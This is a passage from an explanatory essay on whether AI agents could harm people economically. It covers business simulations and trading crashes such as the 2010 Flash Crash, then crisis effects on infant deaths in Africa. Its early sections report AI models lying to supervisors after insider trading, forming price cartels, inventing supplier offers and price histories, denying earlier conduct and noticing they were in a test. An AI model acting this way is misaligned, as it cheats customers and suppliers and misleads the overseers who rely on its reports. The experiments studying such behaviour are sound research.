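Collusion of this kind doesn't require lying, but some other ways of making money do. In 2023 Scheurer and his co-authors had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio, told it that insider trading was unacceptable, and then gave it an illegal tip. The model traded on the tip and lied about it to its supervisors, according to IMD, a Swiss business school. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models might do better on the same test, but newer experiments on other tasks still find deception.

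In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products using real descriptions from Amazon. A model wrote two sales pitches for each product, and 20 customers simulated by another model chose between them. The researchers then trained the first model to write more like the winning pitch. In one version of the training, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. The researchers did not reward dishonesty, and they instructed the models to stay truthful.

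After the second kind of training, Llama's pitches beat the untrained model's in about 56% of comparisons. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. People also preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness extended beyond simulated customers.

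El and Zou ran similar experiments with election statements and social media posts. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm they measured. False information in Qwen's social media posts increased the most, from 1.66% to 4.79%. One such post changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. But the same kind of training reduced false information in Llama's posts from 7.78% to 5.53%.

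The paper emphasises relative changes, such as a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. In absolute terms, that rise is three more misleading pitches per thousand, which sounds smaller. But a company that sends millions of messages would still mislead thousands more customers. The experiment also shows how dishonesty can grow without anyone choosing it, when a firm selects the messages that sell and some of them sell because they are false.

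### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, studies models that run an entire business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) introduced a simulated vending machine to test whether a model could stay coherent over a long period. Each task was easy, but the early models often got worse as the simulation went on. A second version covers a simulated year and adds delayed deliveries and suppliers who try to take advantage of the model (Epoch AI). The model starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance at the end. In the multi-agent version, the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email one another.

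The models became much better at making money, and some did so dishonestly. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,000, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2, according to BusinessDay. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a cartel that Opus 4.6 organised in the Arena, which raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that had run short.

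Conduct improved in one later model and worsened in another. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, which joined fewer cartels than earlier versions but also earned less. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reported that deception had returned. Claude Fable 5 invented a cheaper offer from another distributor to get a discount, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies to control the competitor's prices. In other business simulations run by the company, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

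Claude Opus 5 later competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum it had proposed, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also broke agreements with its competitors. Customers can pay less when price agreements break, but Opus 5 also made up bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

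The newest results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026). Each model ran the business alone six times, and then they competed against each other in four Arena games.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Treatment of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Wrote itself a policy of hiding duplicate shipments |
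| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms |

None of the three colluded, and GPT-6 Sol still earned more than Opus 5 had, so better business skills don't seem to lead inevitably to collusion. All three did deceive suppliers, so the results don't show how much honest versions of the same models would have earned. Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessors and earned less, but it may have differed from them in other ways too. Small differences in the balances may also be due to chance. Opus 5's average of $11,182 on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard has a margin of error of about $2,100 either way, which is more than its lead over Grok 4.7.

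Other researchers have built similar tests with online shops and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that such tests score the agent mainly by the money it accumulates. A model that cheats a supplier therefore loses points only if the cheating costs it money in the simulation.

### Shops with real customers

AI agents have been less ruthless and much less successful in real shops. For *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They told the model to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model to run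 a vending business.

In a second phase, newer models made a profit and the project expanded to New York and London. The Decoder reports that the agents still made legal errors, could be manipulated and tended to be too friendly for business. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal tried a similar kiosk in December 2025, with $1,000 and a second AI agent as chief executive. The agents bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

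The experiments have since become more ambitious. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a shop in San Francisco where Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees to manage. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent and run their own businesses with real money. One business, which prints funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503, and another had made four sales and lost $177.

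The evidence from real shops doesn't show that models behave better whenever the customers are real. The models in the first real shops were older than those that formed cartels in 2026, and many customers were employees who enjoyed tricking the AI shopkeeper. A model that gives away tungsten cubes may be bad at business rather than honest, and later versions may be more competent but less friendly.

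### Would a real firm see the same behaviour?

Nothing the models did in a simulation cost a real supplier any money, and some of them may have detected that the setting wasn't real. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model identified its setting as a simulation. A model that treats the exercise as a game might lie in it but behave honestly in a real company. A model that suspects a safety test might instead behave better than it would unobserved. To find out whether simulations predict real conduct, researchers would have to compare the same model in a simulation and in a real business, with the same instructions and similar chances to cheat.

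The vending test's instructions are also unusually one-sided. They tell the model to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its balance, while a careful company would also tell it to obey the law and keep its contracts. This probably explains some of the misconduct but not all of it. The models tested by Fish and colleagues overcharged without any such phrase, and those tested by El and Zou became more misleading despite an instruction to be truthful. The purchasing agents in the previous section also broke a rule in their instructions. Banning misconduct in the prompt seems to reduce it without reliably preventing it.

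Real firms have accountants, lawyers and suppliers who can stop deliveries or sue. They would probably notice GPT-6 Sol's unpaid goods, because the supplier's records would show the debt. They are less likely to notice an invented offer from a competing distributor, a tactic human buyers also use to get discounts, and they may miss collusion altogether if the programs communicate only through public prices. Automation can also remove human oversight. In Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents made all the business decisions for seven real vending machines, and people helped with ordering or restocking when an agent asked. An employee who only refills the machine has little chance to notice a dishonest email.

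Nobody has reported how often human managers would form a cartel or lie to a supplier if they had the same instructions and the same freedom from punishment as the AI agents in the vending experiments. The experiments can therefore show that AI agents are capable of misconduct, but not that a firm would behave worse after replacing its managers with them.

None of these experiments offered a model more profit in exchange for hunger, illness or death on a large scale. The victims were customers who overpaid, suppliers, competing agents and readers of false posts. A model that lies about the price of soft drinks might still refuse to buy up a district's grain before a shortage, since developers train models hardest against the gravest harms. But it can refuse only if it recognises the harm. The pricing models of Fish and colleagues were shown customers only as sales figures, so they never faced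 a choice between profit and somebody's welfare. A hungry district might also appear to a grain-buying agent only as figures. Researchers could test this by offering two groups of agents the same profitable purchase, telling only one group that families will go without food as a result, and comparing how often each group buys.

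## Can trading algorithms cause or deepen a financial crash?

In a crash, prices fall much further and faster than news about the assets can explain. Trading programs can contribute without lying or colluding if they all sell, or all stop buying, at the same moment. As with food prices, the relevant comparison is with human traders, who can also cause crashes.

### When the buyers disappear

A market is liquid if people can trade quickly without moving the price much. Suppose a share trades at €100 and three orders to buy are waiting: 1,000 shares at €99.95, 1,000 at €99.90 and 1,000 at €95. High-frequency trading firms placed the two higher orders, and a pension fund placed the lowest. An investor who sells 1,000 shares gets €99.95 each. If the trading firms cancel their orders just before the sale, the investor gets €95 each. The price has then dropped 5%, although nobody has learned anything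 new about the company.

The fast firms have good reasons to cancel their orders. They earn a tiny amount per share, so one large move against them can wipe out thousands of small gains. Many of their programs also stop automatically when prices jump, in case the data are wrong. When the firms all protect themselves this way at once, sellers lose buyers when they most need them.

On ordinary days, automation makes trading cheaper. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's automation of price quotes in 2003 and found that as algorithmic trading increased, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, especially for shares in large companies. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) agree that algorithmic trading generally improves liquidity in normal conditions, but add that high-frequency firms struggle to keep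 buying and selling when many assets suffer shocks at once.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices were down about 4% because of worries about European debt. They then fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

The official inquiry by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the fall to a fund company that began selling 75,000 share-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Its program was set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and soon tried to resell them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

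This reselling made the fund's program sell faster. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, a 9% rule calls for selling 900 in the next. If fast firms pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the rule calls for selling 3,600, even though no new long-term buyer has arrived.

At 2:45 the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Individual shares took longer because many firms' programs had shut down. Some shares could be sold only at placeholder prices as low as a cent. Most prices were back near normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

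Later research revised the explanation of the fast firms' role. Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun found in 2017 that the most active high-frequency traders in the futures market traded the same way during the crash as on the days before it. They had never held large positions for long, so they couldn't absorb such a large sale. American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, to make other traders think many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

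The Flash Crash is good evidence that trading programs can deepen a fall within minutes. A person chose to sell $4.1 billion of futures on a nervous day, but a human broker would probably have slowed down as the price collapsed, and the program did not. Prices recovered quickly, so the case is limited evidence about harm outside the market.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Automation can also repeat a mistake very quickly. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital started using new software, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. That server still contained an old function that kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. The server made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders.

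Knight's employees didn't know where the fault was. They tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue from outside investors within days.

Knight's trades moved the prices of dozens of shares but didn't crash the market, and Knight itself took most of the losses. Losses spread much further when funds that invest borrowed money all have to sell at once.

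### How a fire sale feeds itself

A fire sale is forced selling that lowers prices and so forces others to sell. Suppose a fund has assets worth 100, bought with 90 of borrowed money and 10 of its own money, or equity. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, is ten. If prices fall by 2%, the assets are worth 98 but the debt is still 90, so equity falls to 8 and leverage rises to more than twelve. To bring leverage back to ten, the fund must cut its assets to 80 by selling 18 and using the money to repay debt.

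A single small fund could do this without affecting the price. But suppose many funds hold the same bonds and follow the same rule, and the price falls another 1% when each sells 18, and proportionally less when each sells less.

| Round | Price fall | Assets after the fall | Equity | Sale needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 98 | 8 | 18 |
| 2 | 1% | 79.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 71.7 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
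| 4 | 0.14% | 69.0 | 6.8 | 0.9 |

The rounds soon become negligible. By the end each fund has sold about 29, and the original fall of 2% has grown to about 3.6%.

The outcome depends heavily on how far each sale moves the price. If selling 18 lowers the price by 2.5% instead of 1%, the fund's remaining assets fall from 80 to 78, its equity falls to 6, and it has to sell another 18. This time the price eventually falls by about 10%, and each fund loses about 70% of its equity.

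Lenders would demand their money from a human manager too, so software doesn't create the pressure to sell. But it can make prices fall further by leaving buyers less time to respond. If the funds sell over two weeks, pension funds and insurers have time to notice that the bonds are cheap and decide to buy, whereas if programs sell everything in ten minutes, only investors already watching can buy. Software that measures risk better could also help, by making the fund borrow less or sell before it has to.

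The pandemic set off the market crash of early 2020. American shares lost about a third of their value between 19 February and 23 March. Investors who needed cash even sold US government bonds, which usually rise in price when people are frightened. The sellers included hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to profit from small price differences between these bonds and bond futures. As the market became more volatile, automated trading firms offered to trade smaller amounts at each price. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, bought more than $1 trillion of government bonds in about a month to stabilise the market.

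The episode fits the view that algorithms amplify crashes better than the view that they cause them. Lockdowns gave investors a real reason to sell, and borrowed money made them sell more. We can't rerun that month without automated traders to measure how much they contributed.

Hedge funds again sold assets to reduce their debts in 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), citing market participants, finds that these sales contributed to a rise in French government borrowing costs. The disruption spread very little to other markets, and British government bonds continued to trade normally.

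### Similar models and shared suppliers

The example assumed that all the funds followed the same rule. Herding, in which many traders take the same position at once, can come from imitation or from similar models. It didn't require fast computers in 1987, when many funds had bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy that used a formula to sell share futures as prices fell. This selling contributed to the Dow Jones index's 22.6% fall on 19 October.

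Suppose 100 funds each have a 1% chance per day of wrongly deciding to sell everything. If their models fail independently, about one fund a day makes this mistake, and the others can buy what it sells. If they all use the same flawed model, the average number of mistakes is the same, but they all happen together. No fund makes the mistake on about 99 days out of 100, and on the other day all 100 sell at once, which can crash the market.

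Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, develop this argument mathematically. In their model, neither adding more AI agents nor monitoring can remove the risk that comes from a shared underlying AI model, so they recommend limiting in advance how many firms depend on any one model. Their strongest results concern actions that nobody can intercept or undo. Some trades are like that, but exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the Flash Crash. The numbers in their examples are illustrative, so they don't show how large the risk is today.

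Language models make similar mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. If they picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree only a third of the time. The largest and most accurate models made the most similar mistakes. This is a concern if many firms hand trading decisions to the leading models, but models that agree on test questions may not sell the same bonds, because the funds using them have different clients, holdings and instructions.

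The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reported, after talks with high-frequency firms and hedge funds, that trading firms mostly build their own models for now. It also cites the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, as saying that investors' holdings could become less alike if AI lets fund managers offer each client a more personal portfolio. But when IMF staff asked people in the industry about the risks of wider use of generative AI in capital markets, the top answer was herding and concentration.

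Experiments with language-model traders give some support to the optimists. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) gave language models a laboratory task previously used to study herding in people. Each trader received a private clue about an asset's value and could see what others had done. The models relied more on their own clues than people had, so they followed the crowd less. But they could be led to herd by instructions to maximise profit in situations where copying others was the best choice.

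Instructions also mattered in *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Alejandro Lopez-Lira, 2025), an experiment in which models traded with one another in a simulated share market. The models reliably followed their assigned strategies, whether as bargain hunters, trend followers or dealers, and the market produced both bubbles and sensible prices. A market of AI traders might therefore be stable if firms write different instructions and unstable if they write the same ones. Neither experiment included the demands for repayment from lenders that force the funds in the fire-sale example to act together.

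Firms can also fail together because they share a supplier. If several dealers run their software in one company's data centres, an outage there could remove them all from the market at once, even if their trading models have nothing in common. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of heavy reliance on a small group of outside providers. Recent failures of cloud services run by Microsoft and Google led the Bank of England to repeat that financial firms shouldn't depend on a single provider for critical software (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

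### From seeking profit to seeking survival

Danielsson and Uthemann think the greatest danger comes when financial firms switch from maximising profit to trying to survive. In their account, the risk of bankruptcy hardly affects a bank's or fund's decisions in normal times. When bankruptcy becomes a real possibility, the firm sells risky assets, stops lending and hoards cash, which makes other firms less safe. The first to sell gets a good price and the last may fail, so each firm has a reason to sell early. AI could recognise the danger and act on it in minutes, where people might have taken days or weeks.

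Their model reduces the decision to two choices, run or stay. Running pays nothing. Staying costs c, the cost of financing the position, and brings in b if there is no crisis. A crisis happens if the share of traders who get out is larger than the system can withstand. The authors call this limit the system's resilience. AI traders always get out when they try, while human traders succeed only with probability p. If m is the share of traders that are AI, a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below

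(c ÷ b) × [(1 − m) × p + m].

Suppose that staying in the market costs 2 and brings in 5, and that human traders who try to leave succeed half the time. The threshold is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if all traders are human, 0.3 if half are AI, and 0.4 if all are AI. A system that can withstand the exit of a quarter of its traders is safe if they are all human, but not if half or all of them are AI.

The model also predicts quieter markets on most days. Traders with more accurate information run less often when the system is sound, but all run together when it is not. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to reduce daily price swings while making extreme events worse. They also argue that AI will be least reliable in a crisis, because no two crises are alike and past data can't show how the authorities will respond to the next one.

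The formula shows why speed could matter, but it doesn't measure the effect. Much of the result depends on the assumption that software always manages to sell, whereas in the Flash Crash there were no buyers at reasonable prices for many automated orders. The formula also leaves out investors who profit by buying what others are dumping. Faster software would help them too, if they had money to spend and trusted their models in a panic.

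Bank deposits may be a clearer case. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, many of whom were in touch with one another, used phones and computers, not AI agents, to withdraw $42 billion in a day, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. An agent that watches its owner's bank and moves the money at the first bad news would remove the delay while the owner sleeps. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England warns that such systems could speed up movements of deposits and leave less time to respond, even if every agent does exactly what its owner intended.

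### Could a program learn to profit from a crisis?

In April 2025 the Bank of England said an advanced trading model might learn that it earns more when markets are under stress, and then act to make stress more likely.

A trading program could learn to cause turbulence in the same way that the programs in the previous section learned their pricing habits. Suppose a program trains by trial and error and earns €10,000 on a calm day but €50,000 on a turbulent one, when the gaps between buying and selling prices are wide. One day it happens to sell a large block of futures at a quiet moment, at a cost of €10,000, and a turbulent day follows. If such sales cause turbulence more than a quarter of the time, the extra €40,000 from each turbulent day more than covers their cost on average. Training then strengthens the habit, although the program has no plan to harm anyone and its owner may never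 notice.

The program would need enough money to move the market and enough practice to learn the link between its own sales and the turbulence. Severe market stress is rare, so real price data contain few examples. The program could practise in a simulation, but what it learned would help only if real traders reacted as the simulated ones did. It would also have to get past the firm's own limits and the authorities that look for market manipulation.

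Human traders have tried similar schemes, such as Sarao's false orders. AI could make these schemes easier to find and harder to explain afterwards. The Bank of England gave no example of a program that had tried one. It reported that autonomous AI trading models did not yet seem to be widely used, partly because firms lacked the data to train them and feared large losses.

### Has an AI agent caused a crash?

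Official warnings became more frequent in 2025 and 2026, but they are about crashes that could happen. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a public list of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry *Potential Market Crisis from Autonomous AI Trading Systems* classifies the April 2025 warning as a hazard because no such incident had occurred.

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The committee held a similar view in April 2026 but warned that the risks could rise rapidly (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). By November it still considered AI agents to be used only to a limited extent in the most important financial functions.

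A survey by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gives some idea of how close the risk might be. Business Quarter reports that 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support human-controlled decisions, and 46% used agents that could act within set limits. Only 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% with broad autonomy. The figures cover many kinds of financial work, so the share of firms that let agents trade freely may be even smaller.

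Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that AI was reshaping finance "at speed" (Breeden (2026)). She said investors were using it mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that agents that respond to the same trigger in the same way "could amplify volatility in stress" (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*). In November, Hall also warned that AI trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

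The Bank's November 2026 report refers to recent cases outside trading that show how hard it is to control AI agents, whether alone or in groups. It treats them mainly as a sign of growing cyber and operational risks. These cases make it harder to trust that an agent will stay within its limits, but they don't show what thousands of agents would do in a falling market.

### Can anything stop a crash once it starts?

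The oldest safeguard is the circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after a large price move. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20%, the market closes until the next day. A halt gives people time to check the news, find errors and decide to buy. In the Flash Crash, a five-second halt in futures trading helped prices recover.

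A trading halt helps much less when the sellers need money. In the fire-sale example, the fund still has to sell 18 when trading resumes. US circuit breakers stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and shares kept falling until March 23, when the Federal Reserve promised far more support.

Badly designed trading halts can speed up selling. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its share markets after a 7% fall. Investors hurried to sell before the halt, and the markets closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators then suspended the rule. AI traders could learn to anticipate halts in the same way, or move their selling to a market that is still open. Danielsson and Uthemann expect this to make halts less effective than they have been against high-frequency trading.

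A kill switch turns off the trading software itself. At a single firm, it is a sensible protection against a fault like Knight's, provided it works automatically, without waiting for employees to find the cause. Breeden said the Bank was also considering switches that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). She also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does.

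A switch for the whole market would be harder to use well. Officials would have only seconds to tell faulty models from sound ones reacting to terrible news. If they turned off only the AI traders, they would remove buyers as well as sellers, and might cause the loss of liquidity they were trying to prevent. Firms halfway through a hedge would be left exposed.

Regulators use stress tests to find weaknesses in advance. They describe a shock, ask each firm what it would sell, and add up the answers to see whether the sales would cause a second shock. The Bank of England has done this with banks, insurers and funds together. In April 2026, responding to MPs who accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, it said it was preparing AI scenarios for its stress tests, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. In a project called Logos, the Bank of England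 and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, are also putting AI portfolio managers into simulated markets to learn which design features cause herding.

Two years earlier, in *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) had called for similar tests of trading programs based on neural networks. He feared that these programs would make markets more efficient in good times but also "brittle and highly correlated" (quoted in Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*). He wanted firms to test them in artificial markets alongside many other programs. Such tests should catch simple faults, but they are less reliable for advanced models because, as Breeden noted, some behave differently in tests than in real use.

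Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks promise in advance to lend automatically once prices fall by a set amount. AI traders that factored in this promise would gain nothing from a strategy that paid off only if prices fell further. But funds that could count on a rescue might borrow more, so the promise would need to come with limits on debt. Those limits help even if nobody understands the trading models. If the fund in the example had started with fivefold instead of tenfold leverage, the same 2% fall in prices would have forced it to sell 8 instead of 18.

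## Can a financial crash cost lives outside the markets?

The Flash Crash of 2010 had little effect on people who owned no shares, because prices recovered before employers, banks or governments could react. The crash of October 1987 was much larger and share prices took about two years to recover, yet the American economy kept growing. In the crisis of 2008, by contrast, banks lost so much on bad mortgages that they stopped trusting one another, loans became hard to get around the world, and millions of people lost their jobs. Researchers have linked deaths to crises that last for months or years, but not to crashes that reverse within minutes.

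The 2008 crash shows what a crash can do if it lasts. It is little evidence of how dangerous trading programs are, because they didn't make the bad mortgage loans.

### How a crisis spreads to poor countries

When factories in rich countries cut production, they order less copper and oil, and miners and oil workers elsewhere lose wages. In 2009 GlobalCapital reported that Zambia, South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo were losing substantial export earnings, and that Angola's economy would probably shrink by 23% in money terms. Governments of the exporting countries also lose tax revenue and may have to cut spending on clinics or food aid. Foreign donors' budgets are under strain too, which makes it harder for them to make up the difference.

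Borrowing also becomes more expensive in a crisis, because frightened lenders ask for higher interest. Developing countries commonly pay 7–11%, while large rich economies pay 1–4%, according to *Finance can put trade at risk* (2025), a press release from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. A government that has to replace $1 billion of old debt at 11% instead of 7% pays an extra $40 million a year.

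Investors who move their money to safer countries also push down the currency of the country they leave, which makes imported food more expensive there. If a country buys wheat at $250 a tonne and a dollar costs 10 units of its currency, a tonne costs 2,500 units. If the dollar rises to 12.5 units, the same tonne costs 3,125, or 25% more. A global recession can offset this by making grain and fuel cheaper. If wheat fell to $200 a tonne, the importer would again pay 2,500 units. But a family that has lost its wages may not be able to afford food even at the old price.

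### Infant deaths in Africa in 2009

In *How Many More Infants Are Likely to Die in Africa*, World Bank economists Friedman and Schady (2009) tried to estimate how many more infants would die in Africa because of the 2008 financial crisis. They used surveys in which 264,000 women in 30 African countries had listed their children's births and deaths, covering about 639,000 births. They checked whether more infants had died in years when a country's income per person was below its long-run trend. Infant deaths had been falling over the years for many reasons, so they removed the trend to separate the effect of a bad year from those other causes.

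Their results table shows that when income per person was 1% lower, between 0.34 and 0.48 more infants died per 1,000 births, depending on how they modelled the trend. The IMF expected African growth to slow from 4.9% in 2008 to 2.5% in 2009, a difference of 2.4 points. With about 30 million births a year, a rough calculation is

30,000 (thousands of births) × 2.4 × 0.34 to 0.48 = about 24,000 to 35,000 extra deaths.

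Friedman and Schady's country-by-country calculation gave 28,000 to 40,000 infant deaths. When they allowed falls in income to have a different effect from rises, the estimate was 49,000. The journal version, *How many infants likely died in Africa* (2013), gives almost the same overall range, 28,000 to 50,000.

The real uncertainty is wider than this range, which only shows how much the answer changes between versions of the model. Each version also has its own margin of error. The estimate of 0.34 has a standard error of 0.17, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large. The economists also attributed the whole slowdown to the crisis, including Angola's swing from 14.3% growth to an expected 3.6% contraction. When they used a forecast of a milder slowdown, they got only 16,000 to 23,000 deaths. Nobody counted these deaths, and all the surveys date from 2004 or earlier,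 so the estimate assumes that the 2009 downturn affected infants as earlier ones had.

Other estimates at the time were far higher. The World Bank blog post *A sub-prime crisis in the U.S. and infant deaths in Africa* suggested more than 700,000 additional infant deaths. Schady replied in another World Bank post that this figure assumed a 22% fall in Africa's GDP, which by then looked unlikely. Green (2009), in *Another 100m in poverty; 700,000 dead children in Africa*, reported another World Bank forecast of 200,000 to 400,000 extra child deaths a year until 2015 if the crisis persisted. Friedman and Schady's estimate is more credible because it uses records of individual births and a realistic forecast. It amounts to an increase of 1–2%, since more than 3 million African infants died every year without a crisis.

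Almost all the extra deaths were among girls. In the deepest downturns, each additional 1% of lost income was associated with about two more deaths per 1,000 girls and no measurable change for boys. The ratio of boys to girls at birth hardly changed in bad years, so Friedman and Schady suspect that parents or health workers protect boys first when money is short.

### Why deaths often fall in rich countries

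In the United States, infant mortality falls during downturns, according to Schady's post. Adults show a similar pattern. In 2000 the economist Christopher Ruhm found that when a state's unemployment rate rose by one percentage point, total deaths fell by about 0.5%. Fewer people died in traffic accidents and from heart disease, though more died by suicide. In a recession, people drive less and factories pollute less. Most Americans who lose their jobs can still get food and emergency care.

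Results for middle-income countries are mixed, but on balance closer to the American pattern. The exceptions Schady gives are very severe contractions, of perhaps 15% or more, such as two crises in Peru and Indonesia's 1998 crisis. So a crash could slightly reduce deaths in the country where it began and raise them in a country whose people own almost none of the shares.

### When a shipment can't get credit

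A crisis can also interrupt trade directly. A wheat exporter wants to be paid when the ship leaves, but the mill importing it would rather pay after selling the flour. Banks often solve this with a letter of credit, in which the mill's bank promises to pay when it receives documents proving the wheat is on its way. If banks are too nervous to make these promises, the ship may not sail, even though the wheat exists and the mill could have paid for it.

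Exporters depend on this credit more than firms that sell at home. They find it harder to judge whether a foreign customer will pay and to collect the money, and someone has to finance the goods while they are at sea, according to Liberty Street Economics (2011), a blog of the New York Federal Reserve. Mary Amiti and David Weinstein matched Japanese exporters with their main banks and found that firms whose banks were in trouble exported less relative to their domestic sales. An early version of their paper attributed about a third of the fall in Japanese exports during the crises of the 1990s to trade finance.

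*Off the Cliff and Back* (Chor and Manova, 2010) found a similar effect in American imports. At the peak of the 2008 crisis, countries where banks charged each other higher interest exported less to the United States, especially in industries that need a lot of outside finance or have little collateral.

But weaker demand, rather than credit, was probably the main reason trade collapsed. Jonathan Eaton and his co-authors estimated in 2010 that it explained about 80% of the fall. Food shipments should fall less than most, because people can't put off eating the way they can put off buying a car. According to a study cited in UNCTAD's *The financial architecture of global food trading* (2025), one large American agricultural exporter kept its bank finance through the crisis and even expanded, although its customers faced tighter terms. This suggests that small importers in poor countries are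 likely to be more vulnerable to a credit squeeze than large exporters in rich ones.

### Grain traders that work like banks

UNCTAD sees a newer danger in the large trading companies. A few firms, above all Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), Bunge, Cargill and Louis Dreyfus, buy, store and ship much of the world's traded grain. After 2010, stricter rules made it more expensive for banks to finance individual shipments. UNCTAD argues that banks now lend to the big traders instead, and that the traders finance farmers and customers much as a bank would.

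Much of this works through structured credit, which turns a future payment into something investors can buy today. Suppose a trader borrows $50 million from its banks, buys wheat and sells it to mills that will pay in 90 days. The trader sells its claim to these payments to a separate company, which raises the cash by selling short-term securities to investors. The trader then repays the banks and borrows again for the next cargo. If it sells each claim after ten days instead of waiting 90 days for payment, the same $50 million can finance about 36 cargoes a year rather than about four. At least six of the eleven traders that UNCTAD examined sold claims this way in 2024.

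The arrangement moves more grain with the same money, but the trader needs investors to keep buying and banks to keep lending. At the end of 2023, ADM reported $12.9 billion of available funds. Only $1.4 billion was cash, and $500 million of that was in foreign subsidiaries. The other $11.5 billion was unused credit that its banks had promised.

A sudden price rise could test those promises, and automated trading could make the rise faster or larger. A trader that stores a million tonnes of wheat usually sells futures to protect itself against a fall in price. If wheat rises by €50 a tonne, the trader has to pay €50 million into its futures account almost at once. Its wheat is also worth €50 million more, but it won't receive that money until it sells the wheat. If the price falls back by the evening, the trader needs the cash only briefly. But if the price stays high during a banking crisis,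 the trader may have to ask for loans when its banks are short of money.

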